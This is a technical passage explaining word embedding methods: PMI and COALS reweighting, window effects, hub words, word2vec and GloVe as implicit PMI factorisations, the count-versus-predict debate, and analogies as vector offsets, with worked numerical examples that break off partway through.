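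Compression was essential to this result. Correcting for guessing lowers the 64.4% score to 52.5%. With the same correction, the uncompressed table scored 16%, and vectors of two or three numbers scored 13%. Landauer and Dumais found the best length by trying many on the same 80 questions, and they concede that this benefited somewhat from chance. But scores were near their maximum over a fairly broad range of lengths around 300, so the peak is unlikely to be just luck.

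### Why common words dominate raw counts

Two words that have nothing to do with each other still co-occur by accident. In a text of N words with a window of W words, Lowe puts the expected number of accidental co-occurrences of a word t and a context word b at

W × N × p(t) × p(b)

where p(t) and p(b) are the probabilities of the two words. HAL's rescaling removes the effect of p(t) but not of p(b), so the columns for common words have the largest numbers in almost every row and contribute most to the distances.

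Keeping only the columns that vary most, as Lund and Burgess did, makes this worse. Lowe shows that a column's expected variance also grows with the frequency of its word, even if that word is unrelated to every row. A rarer, more informative context word is therefore kept only if it is very strongly associated with some of the row words. Bullinaria and Levy, in *Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics*, confirmed that variance and frequency are so closely correlated that ranking columns by either gives very similar results.

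Throwing out the columns for common context words discards counts that are reliable because they are large. A rare context word may be very informative about meaning, but its count of one or two could easily be an accident. It is better to keep both kinds of column and correct each cell for chance.

### Reweighting the table

Here is another invented table, in which "coffee" and "road" often occur with "the" and "tea" seldom does:

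| | the | drink | drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| tea | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| road | 60 | 0 | 20 |

On the raw counts, the cosine between "coffee" and "road" is 0.90, and the cosine between "coffee" and "tea" is 0.71. The nearest neighbour of "coffee" is therefore "road", only because of the counts for the word "the".

PMI compares each count with what chance predicts, which is the row total times the column total divided by the grand total. For "coffee" and "the" this is 80 × 130 / 190, or about 55. The actual count of 60 is 1.1 times as large, and the base-2 logarithm of 1.1 is 0.13. "Tea" and "the" co-occur about half as often as chance predicts, which gives a PMI of about −1. Pairs that never co-occur have a PMI of minus infinity. In a real corpus, low counts and zeros are often accidents of a limited sample, and positive PMI replaces every negative value with 0:

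| | the | drink | drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0 |
| tea | 0 | 1.66 | 0 |
| road | 0.13 | 0 | 1.25 |

The cosine of "coffee" with "tea" is now 0.88, and with "road" it is 0.05. The nearest neighbour of "coffee" has changed from "road" to "tea", although the text is the same.

COALS (correlated occurrence analogue to lexical semantics) makes a similar correction. Rohde (2005), in *semantic similarity*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, recommended it as a co-occurrence model similar to LSA. He described it in full in a paper with Laura Gonnerman and David Plaut. COALS counts words up to four places away, giving nearer ones more weight, and ignores grammatical words such as "the". It then replaces each count c with a correlation:

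(T c − r k) / √( r (T − r) k (T − k) )

Here r is the row total, k the column total and T the grand total. The top of the fraction is 0 when the count equals the count expected by chance. COALS sets negative correlations to 0 and takes the square root of positive ones, which makes weak associations count for more. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a rare pair cannot get the very high scores that PMI sometimes gives. Even with "the" left in, this weighting makes "tea" the nearest neighbour of "coffee" in the example, with a cosine of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for "road".

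### Which settings work best

Bullinaria and Levy compared these choices systematically in 2007 on the British National Corpus, about 90 million words. They varied the weighting, the distance measure, the size and shape of the window, the number of columns, and the amount and quality of the text. Besides TOEFL, they used three tests of their own. In the first, a related word such as "sister" had to be closer to "brother" than randomly chosen words were. In the second, each of 530 words from 53 categories, such as metals and sports, had to be closest to the centre of its own category. The third did the same with 1,200 words and 12 parts of speech.

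Positive PMI with the cosine was best on all three tests of meaning and did well on parts of speech. It scored 85.0% on TOEFL, against 75.0% for the same researchers' previous best method. Of the 14 combinations of weighting and distance tested, the one most like HAL's, Euclidean distance with no correction for chance, came eleventh on TOEFL. City-block distance on the same vectors came fifth, which fits Lund and Burgess's finding that it predicted reaction times better.

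They also tested the encyclopedia text that Landauer and Dumais had used. With positive PMI, a narrow window and no compression, they scored 72.5% on TOEFL, against 64.4% for LSA. A table can therefore do well without compression, even though Landauer and Dumais's uncompressed table scored only about 37% before the correction for guessing. A table of words by documents benefits much more from compression because it contains little direct information about which words surround a given word.

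Text quality also mattered. Bullinaria and Levy collected 168 million words from internet newsgroups, the same kind of source HAL used, and got much worse results than with equal amounts of text from the British National Corpus. Some of HAL's stranger neighbours may therefore be due to the Usenet text rather than the method.

Grammatical words were useful once the weighting corrected for chance. The 150 or so most common words, most of them grammatical, were enough by themselves for a TOEFL score of around 65%.

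In 2012 Bullinaria and Levy moved to about two billion words of British web pages and added compression. Ordinary singular value decomposition improved positive PMI only slightly. They got larger gains by reducing the influence of the strongest patterns. Normally each pattern counts in proportion to its singular value. When they raised the singular values to the power 0.25, a pattern with 16 times the singular value of another counted only twice as much. Leaving out the strongest 100 patterns worked about as well. The context words that contributed most to the strongest pattern included "john", "james", "dr" and "mr", which suggests that it mainly separated people's names from other words. Such a pattern explains a lot of the variation in the counts but helps little in finding synonyms for a word like "enormously".

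The TOEFL score reached 100% with the flattened patterns and vectors of 5,000 numbers. Bullinaria and Levy warned against taking this at face value, since they had tried many settings on only 80 questions. Most reasonable ways of choosing settings without picking the top score gave about 97.5%. The improvement from compression is better supported. When they divided the text into 12 separate parts, it was statistically significant on all four tests they used that year.

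These results support the idea that distances between vectors can reflect meaning. But they also show that it makes little sense to talk about a word's neighbours without saying how the space was built, since "close" means something different in HAL, in LSA and in a positive-PMI space.

### Narrow and wide contexts

The size of the context window affects what kind of relation makes two words neighbours. Take the sentence "she drank coffee from a chipped cup". With a window of one word on each side, "coffee" has the contexts "drank" and "from", and "cup" has only "chipped", so they share no contexts. With a window of ten, each word has six contexts, and they share five: "she", "drank", "from", "a" and "chipped". A wide window gives words that occur together nearly the same contexts, whether or not one could replace the other. A narrow window favours words that fit between the same immediate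 neighbours, such as "splendid" and "wonderful" in "a splendid time" and "a wonderful time".

Sahlgren's two lists for "knife" had only one word in common. He argues that a table of words by documents generally captures associates, while a table of words by neighbouring words captures substitutes. He reports that the two kinds of space also overlapped very little in the experiments for his dissertation, *The Word-Space Model* (2006).

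This division is too sharp for LSA. Gruenenfelder (2015) points out that two words can be related in LSA without ever occurring together. "Gears" and "brakes" in the table above are an example. Compression turns some indirect links into similarity, but these links run through shared documents, so they tend to join words on the same subject, which need not be substitutes. This may be why LSA did better on associated words in the re-analysis by Jones and colleagues.

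Researchers have used windows from a couple of words to a hundred, and Sahlgren notes that they seldom had a theoretical reason for their choice. HAL's ten-word window lies between these extremes, which helps explain why "songs" and "album" are neighbours of "beatles". Sahlgren favours narrow windows for finding words that can substitute for each other. He cites a 1955 experiment in which people could almost always identify the sense of an ambiguous word from just the two words on either side.

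Bullinaria and Levy's best window was narrower still, at one word on each side. Only on TOEFL did slightly better results come from a wider window, which covered four words and gave nearer words more weight. On the much smaller encyclopedia, the best window was two words for TOEFL and around eight for sorting words into categories. Wide windows collect more counts, which makes up for a shortage of text, so they can do better on a small corpus even when the aim is to find similar words.

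### Tests of similarity and relatedness

How good a space seems also depends on whether the test measures similarity or association. Two widely used tests, WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, are collections of word pairs rated by people. Researchers rank the pairs by cosine and compare that ranking with the ranking by human rating. In WordSim-353, associated words get high ratings as well as similar ones. Raters for SimLex-999 were told to judge only similarity. On a scale from 0 to 10, "coast" and "shore" score about 9 in both collections, but "clothes" and "closet" score 8 in WordSim-353 and only about 2 in SimLex-999.

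A space that puts "clothes" next to "closet" gains on WordSim-353 and loses on SimLex-999, so a high WordSim-353 score is poor evidence that neighbours are substitutes. SimLex-999 is better at excluding associates, but it does not measure substitution either. Its raters gave low scores to opposites such as "old" and "new", which can replace each other in many sentences. Bullinaria and Levy's test with related pairs instead counted "black" and "white" as a pair that should be close. The proximity account also predicts that opposites will be close, so a model can lose points on SimLex-999 for fitting that prediction.

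### Words that are close to too many others

Every word has a nearest neighbour, even if nothing in the vocabulary is much like it. Some words, known as hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. "Huge" may be one, since it appears in HAL's short printed lists as a neighbour of both "monopoly" and "woman".

Hubs are mainly a problem in spaces with many dimensions. On a flat map, a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most five others. In 300 dimensions, a word at the centre can be the single nearest neighbour of 600 others, if they lie one unit away in both directions along each axis. Each outer word is then one unit from the centre but at least √2 (about 1.4) units from every other outer word.

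Real vectors are less regular, but a similar effect occurs. The average squared distance from any point to all the words in a space equals its squared distance from their average vector plus a constant. A word near the average vector is therefore closer, on average, to the other words. Words that occur a little in every kind of context are likely to be near it, and raw counts make this more likely by giving all words large numbers in the same few columns.

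This is a problem for the proximity account, which treats a short distance as a sign that two words are used alike. A hub may be first on a word's list only because it is near the middle. Also, if two words can replace each other, the relation should hold in both directions, but the central word is the nearest neighbour of 600 words and they cannot all be its nearest neighbour.

Defenders of the account can reply that the problem comes from reading the lists too simply. One remedy is to subtract the average vector from every word's vector before calculating cosines. Another is to accept two words as neighbours only if each is on the other's list. Hubs also affect tests like TOEFL less, because a hub can cause an error only if it is one of the four alternatives. With these replies, defenders keep the claim that similar words tend to be close, but give up the simpler claim that the closest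 words must be similar.

### Lists that change

Two training runs on the same text can also produce different neighbours, because trained embeddings usually start from random numbers. If the runs differ only by a rotation of the whole space, all distances stay the same, and so do the neighbours. Neighbours can change when the runs produce different distances between words.

Counting has no random step, so the same text and settings always give the same table. But any corpus is only a sample of the language. Bullinaria and Levy split the British National Corpus into two halves of 44.8 million words, built a space from each, and compared each word's vector in one half with vectors from the other. In general, a word was closest to itself, further from a related word, and furthest from an unrelated one. The differences were less clear for rare words, and even less clear when they used two samples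 of only 4.6 million words.

The order of a neighbour list is less stable than the distances behind it. If two candidates have cosines of 0.61 and 0.60, a few extra sentences of training text can swap them. Landauer and Dumais reported an unexplained dip in their model's TOEFL scores at 200 dimensions and noted that very small changes in cosines could alter which answer it chose.

A single list of neighbours from a single space is therefore weak evidence for the proximity account, particularly when the word is rare. We should not read much into "threat" coming before "huge" among HAL's neighbours of "monopoly". Defenders of the account can answer that their case rests on averages over many words, which Bullinaria and Levy's split suggests are fairly stable. They can also build several spaces and keep only the neighbours that recur. This works well against accidents of sampling or training,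 but it does not remove hubs or associates, which can recur in every space built in the same way.

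## What word2vec and GloVe learn from the same counts

The spaces described so far all start from a table of counts. Word2vec, which looked like a new kind of method in 2013, doesn't build a table. It gives every word a short vector of random numbers and adjusts the numbers a little at each step as it reads through the text. But it learns from the same kind of information as HAL's table contains, because the loss that training reduces depends on the text only through how often each pair of words co-occurs.

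### Real pairs and random pairs

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google described the best-known version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). Each word has two vectors, one for when it is at the centre of the window and one for when it is a context word. Skip-gram was originally trained to predict the context words from the centre word. Computing those predictions exactly involves the whole vocabulary at every step, which is too slow with hundreds of thousands of words. Negative sampling replaces the prediction task with the easier one of distinguishing real pairs of words from random ones.

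In "she drank coffee from a chipped cup", one real pair is "coffee" and "drank". The program also draws a few context words at random from the vocabulary, such as "senate" and "gravel", and pairs them with "coffee". It estimates the probability that a pair is real from the dot product of the centre word's vector w and the context word's vector c:

σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

This is 0.5 when the product is 0 and approaches 1 as the product grows. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

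loss = −log σ(w · c) − Σ log σ(−w · n)

where c is the real context word and the sum runs over the k random words n. The first term is small when the real pair has a large product, and the others are small when the random pairs have strongly negative products.

To lower the loss, each training step adds a small multiple of (1 − σ(w · c)) c to w, which pulls "coffee" towards "drank". It also subtracts a small multiple of σ(w · n) n for each random word, which pushes "coffee" away from "senate" and "gravel". The steps get smaller as the estimates improve. For the real pair, the factor 1 − σ(w · c) falls from 0.5 when w · c is 0 to about 0.05 when w · c is 3. The context vectors move in the same way.

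The vectors for "coffee" and "tea" end up close together because training moves both toward the same context vectors, such as those for "drank" and "cup". No training step compares "coffee" with "tea" directly.

Several details of word2vec resemble corrections researchers had already made to count tables. Mikolov and colleagues wanted to reduce the influence of words like "the", so their program skips many occurrences of common words. It discards each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is typically about 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text loses almost 99% of its occurrences. Skipping common words this way made training two to ten times as fast and improved the vectors of rarer words.

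Word2vec also picks a new window size at random for each centre word. If the maximum is five, an adjacent word is always inside the window, but a word five places away is inside it only a fifth of the time. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan explain in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015) that this amounts to weights of 5/5, 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5. HAL's weights for a five-word window, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, have the same proportions.

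### The best possible products are PMI values

If "coffee" and "drank" form a real pair 40 times, the same term appears 40 times in the total loss, so one can write it once and multiply it by 40. Grouping all the terms this way leaves an expression whose only information about the text is co-occurrence counts.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), used this to work out which products would make the loss as small as possible. (This is Omer Levy, not the Joseph Levy who worked with Bullinaria.) Suppose that a word and a context word form A real pairs in the text, and that the program is expected to draw them as a random pair B times. With x for the product of their vectors, their share of the loss is

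−A log σ(x) − B log σ(−x)

This is smallest when σ(x) = A / (A + B), so that the estimated probability equals the true proportion of real pairs. It follows that eˣ = A/B, or x = log(A/B). B is k times the number of co-occurrences that chance predicts, so

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Suppose "coffee" and "drank" co-occur 40 times when chance predicts 2, and the program draws five random words for each real pair. It will then produce about 10 random pairs of "coffee" and "drank". The best estimate that such a pair is real is 40/50, or 0.8, which requires a product of log 4, or 1.39. The PMI is log 20, or 3.00, and subtracting log 5, or 1.61, gives the same number. (These logarithms are natural ones, which changes only the units of PMI.)

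If the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, the shift is log k for every pair, which is zero if k is 1. But word2vec normally draws them in proportion to frequency raised to the power 0.75, which slightly favours rare words. The optimum is then a version of PMI with the context words' probabilities adjusted in the same way.

### GloVe fits the logarithms of the counts

GloVe (global vectors) makes the connection with counting explicit, because it builds the table first and then trains vectors to fit it. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, normally counted context words up to ten places away on either side, with a word d places away adding 1/d to the count. They then chose vectors to minimise

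Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + bⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here Xᵢⱼ is the count for word i and context word j. Each word has a number bᵢ and each context word a number bⱼ, which can account for how common they are. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for larger ones. A pair with a count of 1 gets a weight of about 0.03, and a pair that never co-occurs gets a weight of 0. Zeros make up 75% to 95% of the table, so most cells don't affect GloVe's training.

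Pennington and colleagues used logarithms because they wanted differences between vectors to represent differences in meaning. In their corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about a twelfth as likely. For "water" and "fashion" the ratios were close to 1, because "water" is related to both words and "fashion" to neither. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the vector for "ice" minus the vector for "steam" should have a large positive dot product with the context vector for "solid" and a negative dot product with the context vector for "gas".

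Levy and colleagues point out that if bᵢ and bⱼ were fixed at the logarithms of the two words' total counts, the products would again approximate PMI minus a constant. GloVe learns bᵢ and bⱼ instead, so its products can differ from PMI. It also has no equivalent of word2vec's random pairs, which provide some information about words that never occur together.

GloVe's final vector for a word is the sum of its word vector and its context vector. Pennington and colleagues did this because averaging out noise usually improved scores a little. Levy and colleagues found that it also changes what counts as similar. For two words x and y, the dot product of the sums is

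(wₓ + cₓ) · (w_y + c_y) = wₓ · w_y + cₓ · c_y + wₓ · c_y + cₓ · w_y

The first two terms compare the contexts of the two words, which is second-order similarity. The last two are large when the words occur near each other, which is first-order similarity. Adding the vectors therefore brings associates such as "cradle" and "baby" closer together, so GloVe's neighbours should be somewhat less like substitutes than without this step.

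GloVe is still in use. Stanford NLP, the university's language-processing group, offers a newer set of vectors labelled 2024 alongside the originals.

### Short vectors cannot match every PMI value

Levy and Goldberg's formula gives the best value for each product separately. The products can all reach these values at once only if the vectors have enough dimensions, and in practice they have far too few. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of at most 1,000 dimensions. With so few dimensions, some products must miss their best values, and we cannot tell from the formula which ones.

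For pairs that never co-occur, the target is minus infinity, which no vectors can reach. In word2vec, once the dot product for such a pair is about −5, the estimated probability that the pair is real is below 1%, and lowering the dot product further barely reduces the loss. The loss also gives more weight to pairs of common words, because they appear more often among both the real and the random pairs. Singular value decomposition minimises squared error with equal weight on every cell, so a single extremely negative cell can matter more than many moderate ones.

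Even exact dot products between word and context vectors would not fully determine the word vectors. If we double the first number in every word vector and halve the first number in every context vector, all the dot products stay the same. But the distances between word vectors change, and so can each word's nearest neighbours.

Levy and Goldberg's experiments show that closeness to the optimum poorly predicts how useful the vectors are. With k set to 1, an uncompressed table of positive PMI came within 0.0001% of the best possible value of the loss. Word2vec with 1,000 numbers per word missed it by 7.4%, and compressed positive PMI missed it by 24.2%. Yet at their best settings all three scored between 0.67 and 0.69 on WordSim-353. On grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec got 62.7% right, compared with 46.6% for the uncompressed table and 44.8%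 for the compressed one. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec did better here because it gives more weight to frequent pairs, which include grammatical words like "the" and "had".

### An exact answer for a close approximation

Levy and Goldberg had solved word2vec's exact problem without limiting the number of dimensions in the vectors. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) kept that limit, simplified the loss, and found which vectors training produces.

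Near zero, the curve log(1 + e^(−x)) is almost a parabola. With the parabola in its place, and up to a constant factor, the loss for words i and j becomes

Pᵢⱼ (x²/4 − x) + PᵢPⱼ (x²/4 + x)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together, PᵢPⱼ is the probability that chance predicts, and x is the product of their vectors. The minimum of this expression is at

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

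These values make up the target matrix. Each cell is the difference between the actual and the chance probability, divided by the average of the two. For moderate values it is almost the same as PMI, but it cannot go below −2 or above 2:

| Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI (natural logarithm) | Target matrix |
|---|---|---|
| never | −∞ | −2 |
| half as often | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| as often | 0 | 0 |
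| twice as often | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 20 times as often | 3.00 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times as often | 6.91 | 2.00 |

These limits remove PMI's infinite values and curb its bias towards rare pairs.

Karkada and colleagues also chose weights that make every cell count equally. Apart from constants, the total loss is then the squared error between the target matrix and the table of products of the vectors. The best vectors of d numbers come from the d strongest eigenvectors. As in the coffee, tea and road example, each number is the word's weight in a pattern times the square root of that pattern's eigenvalue. The solution is unique except for rotations and reflections of the whole space, which do not affect distances.

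The simplified model also learns these patterns in a definite order. If the vectors start out very small, the strength of each pattern stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at its eigenvalue λ. The time this takes is about

(1/λ) log(λ/s)

where s is the pattern's strength at the start. The coffee table T had eigenvalues of about 197, 81 and 1. If it were the target and each pattern started at 0.01, the "drinks" pattern would appear first and the "road" pattern after about twice as long. The pattern that separates coffee from tea would take about 90 times as long as the first. Stopping the training early therefore has much the same effect as using shorter vectors, since both leave out the weaker patterns.

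Karkada and colleagues tested this on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers. The three strongest patterns in both word2vec and their model corresponded to common Wikipedia topics. The words closest to the first were names such as "jones", "scott" and "frank", those closest to the second included "government" and "council", and those closest to the third included "located" and "adjacent". Bullinaria and Levy's strongest pattern, from British web pages, was also mostly about people's names. Weaker patterns included warfare and Britain, but by about the hundredth they no longer had an obvious meaning.

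They also compared five sets of vectors on two kinds of test. The Google analogies are questions with a missing word, such as "man is to woman as king is to ?". MEN, like WordSim-353, is a collection of word pairs with human ratings, and the scores on both are correlations with those ratings.

| Vectors | Google analogies | MEN | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
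| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Target matrix, compressed directly | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Positive PMI, compressed | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, compressed | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Compressing the target matrix directly, without training, gives nearly the same results as word2vec. Plain PMI does badly on everything. Karkada and colleagues explain that the squared error gives too much weight to pairs that rarely co-occur, whose PMI is extremely negative.

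In the table, positive PMI is as good as word2vec at ranking word pairs by similarity but 17 percentage points worse at analogies. Two spaces can therefore place the same words close together and still differ in how well their offsets match. One possible reason for the gap is that positive PMI replaces all negative values with zero, while the target matrix keeps information about which words occur together less often than chance predicts. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the target matrix also limits the high values.

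### What the result assumes

The most important difference between the simplified model and word2vec is that the simplified model has tied vectors, so each word uses the same vector as a centre word and as a context word. This removes the freedom to stretch one set of vectors and shrink the other. It also means that the dot product of the vectors for "road" and "street" must both approximate how often the words occur together and determine the cosine between them. Word2vec uses a different product for each purpose.

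Replacing the loss with a parabola is accurate only when the products are fairly small. In separate tests on 41 million words of American English and news, it hardly changed how the patterns grew, except late in training. The choice of weights matters more because it makes the patterns develop independently, whereas in real word2vec they mix slightly. Karkada and colleagues argue that word2vec's usual settings come close to these weights, since they also reduce the influence of common words. For arbitrary weights, there is no known formula for the best short vectors, and finding them is computationally hard in general.

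The account of the order of learning also assumes that the vectors start very small and that training uses the whole text at once, in infinitely small steps. Karkada and colleagues' derivation is not fully rigorous for random starting vectors. Their experiments used ordinary batches and larger starting values, and the results still matched the predictions closely. They did not test very large models or compare their vectors with GloVe's.

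### Why similar rows give similar vectors

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg wrote that word2vec should intuitively give similar vectors to words with similar contexts, but that they knew of no formal proof. A proof for the simplified model takes only a few lines.

An eigenvector v of the target matrix M satisfies M v = λ v. For word i, this means that the sum of Mᵢⱼ vⱼ over all words j equals λ vᵢ. The word's coordinate for this pattern is √λ vᵢ, and replacing vᵢ with the sum divided by λ gives

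coordinate of word i = (1/√λ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ vⱼ

The sum is the dot product, or projection, of the word's row of co-occurrence statistics in the target matrix on the eigenvector. Each number in the word's short vector is therefore one such projection divided by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

Table T from the coffee example shows that this works. The row for coffee is (100, 98, 0), and the "drinks" pattern has weights of 0.711, 0.704 and 0. The projection is 100 × 0.711 + 98 × 0.704, or about 140. Dividing by √197 gives 9.98, the same coordinate as before. The same calculation for tea, whose row is (98, 98, 0), gives 9.87.

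If two words have identical rows, their vectors are identical too. If their rows are only similar, the distance between their vectors is at most the distance between the rows divided by √λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue kept. The main claim of the proximity account, that words with similar rows have nearby vectors, therefore follows from the training objective. Words that seldom occur together, like "road" and "street", can still be close, even though the product of their vectors is used both to fit co-occurrence and to measure similarity, because the cell for the pair is only one of 10,000 in each row.

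Words with different rows can also end up with close vectors, because compression can erase the difference between the rows, as it did for coffee and tea. It is therefore safer to infer close vectors from similar use than the reverse, particularly when the vectors are short.

The derivation also doesn't guarantee that words with similar vectors can substitute for each other, because that still depends on the window. Karkada and colleagues used a window of up to 32 words, which favours words on the same subject. This fits the topics they found in the strongest patterns.

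Levy and Goldberg found that, when compressing a table, multiplying each pattern by the square root of its singular value worked much better on tests of meaning than the natural choice of multiplying by the full value. They had no theoretical explanation. In the simplified model, the square root follows from the training objective, because the two vectors in a product share each pattern's strength equally. This doesn't explain why the neighbours are better, but taking the square root does reduce the dominance of the strongest patterns, which Bullinaria and Levy had found helpful.

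### Does prediction beat counting?

These results bear on a dispute that began soon after word2vec appeared. Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014), in *Don't count, predict!*, compared 36 count models with 48 versions of word2vec, all trained on the same 2.8 billion words. They used word2vec's other main method, which predicts the middle word of a window from the sum of the vectors around it. They had worked with count models for years and admitted they had secretly hoped that word2vec would turn out to be hype.

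It did not. The table gives each type's best score on six of their tests, then the scores of the setting that was worst overall. Correlations are multiplied by 100.

| Test | Best count | Best word2vec | Worst count setting | Worst word2vec setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 62 | 75 | 16 | 60 |
| MEN | 72 | 80 | 21 | 68 |
| TOEFL synonyms | 76 | 91 | 49 | 71 |
| Sorting 402 nouns into 21 categories | 66 | 75 | 24 | 65 |
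| Typical subjects and objects of verbs | 41 | 41 | −6 | 33 |
| Google analogies | 49 | 68 | 1 | 27 |

Word2vec also did better than the count models on both parts of WordSim-353. It scored 80 against 70 on similar pairs such as "king" and "queen", and 70 against 59 on pairs that are related but not similar, such as "family" and "planning". It was also much harder to choose a bad setting for word2vec than for the count models.

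Some evidence suggested that prediction itself was not the reason word2vec beat the count models. An older set of vectors by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, also trained by prediction, scored only 48 on WordSim-353 and 56 on TOEFL, well below the best count models. Baroni and colleagues noted that they would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had used these vectors instead of word2vec's. Count models could also do much better than 76% on TOEFL, since Bullinaria and Levy had already reached 85% with positive PMI on a much smaller corpus. Baroni and colleagues acknowledged that count settings they had not tried might have done somewhat better.

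Levy and colleagues argued the following year that word2vec owed much of its advantage to its settings. They applied these settings, such as random window sizes and the removal of common words, to count tables. One of the most useful was raising the counts of context words to the power 0.75. If two context words occur 10,000 times and 10 times, their probabilities normally differ by a factor of 1,000, but the power reduces this to about 178. This raises the rarer word's estimated probability, which lowers its PMI values and partly corrects PMI's bias towards rare words. The 0.75 power alone improved scores by more than three points per task on average.

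When the settings of each method could be adjusted with similar freedom, no method was consistently better than the others. Changing one setting often made more difference than switching to a better algorithm or using a larger corpus. Baroni and colleagues were right that word2vec as released beat the count models in common use, but Levy and colleagues give good reason to doubt that prediction was the cause.

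Karkada and colleagues' results strengthen this conclusion for analogies, where compressed count models had looked weakest. Replacing positive PMI with their target matrix closes most of the gap to word2vec without prediction. This took about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card, compared with about two hours to train a model. The speed advantage may not hold for large vocabularies, because the full matrix grows with the square of the number of words. It would have 90 billion entries for the 300,000 words that Baroni and colleagues used.

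Researchers studying the geometry of embeddings now often start from the target matrix. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) base their analyses on its eigenvectors. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) takes all its word embeddings from the eigenvectors of a centred version of the matrix, with no training.

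## The arithmetic account: relations as differences between vectors

Forty years before word2vec, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) described analogy geometrically in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*. They suggested that judging an analogy is like judging similarity, except that the direction from one thing to another matters as well as the distance.

### Analogies as parallelograms

Rumelhart and Abrahamson's space came from people's ratings rather than from text. The psychologist Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different 30 common mammals were from one another, on a scale from 0 to 10. Multidimensional scaling fitted these ratings reasonably well in three dimensions, which corresponded roughly to size, ferocity and likeness to humans. To solve "A is to B as C is to ?" in this space, one starts at C and takes the same step that leads from A to B. This ends at the ideal point, C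 + B − A, which forms a parallelogram with the other three. Usually no animal lies exactly there, so Rumelhart and Abrahamson predicted that people would tend to choose the nearest one on offer.

In their first experiment, 35 students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to ?". The animals were random, so most of the relations had no obvious name. The students ranked the option closest to the ideal point first 71% of the time, and the most distant option first less than 5% of the time.

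If only the ideal point matters, two problems with the same ideal point should get the same answers. One such pair is "gorilla is to deer as bear is to ?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to ?". Across twelve pairs, the answers were broadly similar but differed more than chance would explain, even without the two pairs that differed most, so the rule is an approximation.

In the last experiment, 25 students learned about three invented animals only from analogies like "sheep is to cat as bof is to bear". They then rated how different each invented animal was from the 30 real ones. Their ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances between the real animals and the points that Rumelhart and Abrahamson had picked for the invented ones. The bof's point was between the elephant and the camel. Most of the students who described the bof thought it was large, and several compared it to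 a camel or a giraffe.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not think the parallelogram model was completely general. Mammals differ from each other on shared scales such as size, but it is hard to say where the word "animal" would go. Later tests on people, such as those in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), found that the parallelogram fits some relations much better than others.

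### Similar words and similar relations

An analogy can hold between things that are otherwise unlike, and Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, distinguished analogy from literal similarity on this basis. An atom is like the solar system because electrons go around a nucleus as planets go around the sun, although an electron has little else in common with a planet.

Peter Turney's *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006) calls likeness between two things attributional similarity and likeness between two relations relational similarity. Relational similarity can be estimated from attributional similarity. In "mason is to stone as carpenter is to wood", for example, masons resemble carpenters and stone resembles wood, so one could score the analogy by adding the two similarities. Turney's *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (2008) reports that the best method of this kind got 35% on 374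 multiple-choice analogies from the SAT, the US college entrance test. That is better than guessing, but his own method had scored 56% in *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis* (2005), about the same as the human average of 57%.

Turney's method needs a table with a row for each pair of words, such as "mason" and "stone", and columns for the phrases that connect them in text. If offsets match, this table is unnecessary because the vectors of single words already contain the relations between them.

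### King minus man plus woman

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found signs that differences between vectors capture relations between words. They used vectors from a neural network they trained to predict the next word in broadcast news. The offset from "apple" to "apples" was roughly the same as the offset from "car" to "cars". They made the simplifying assumption that all pairs of words with the same relation are separated by the same offset. To answer "a is to a\* as b is to ?", their offset method calculates a\* − a + b and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result.

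Here are some invented vectors with three numbers each. In real embeddings, the numbers do not come with labels.

| | person | male or female | royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| woman | 8 | −4 | 1 |
| king | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| queen | 1 | −4 | 8 |
| prince | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| princess | 7 | −4 | 4 |
| crown | 0 | 0 | 9 |

For "man is to woman as king is to ?", the method calculates king − man + woman:

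(4 − 8 + 8, 4 − 4 − 4, 7 − 1 + 1) = (4, −4, 7)

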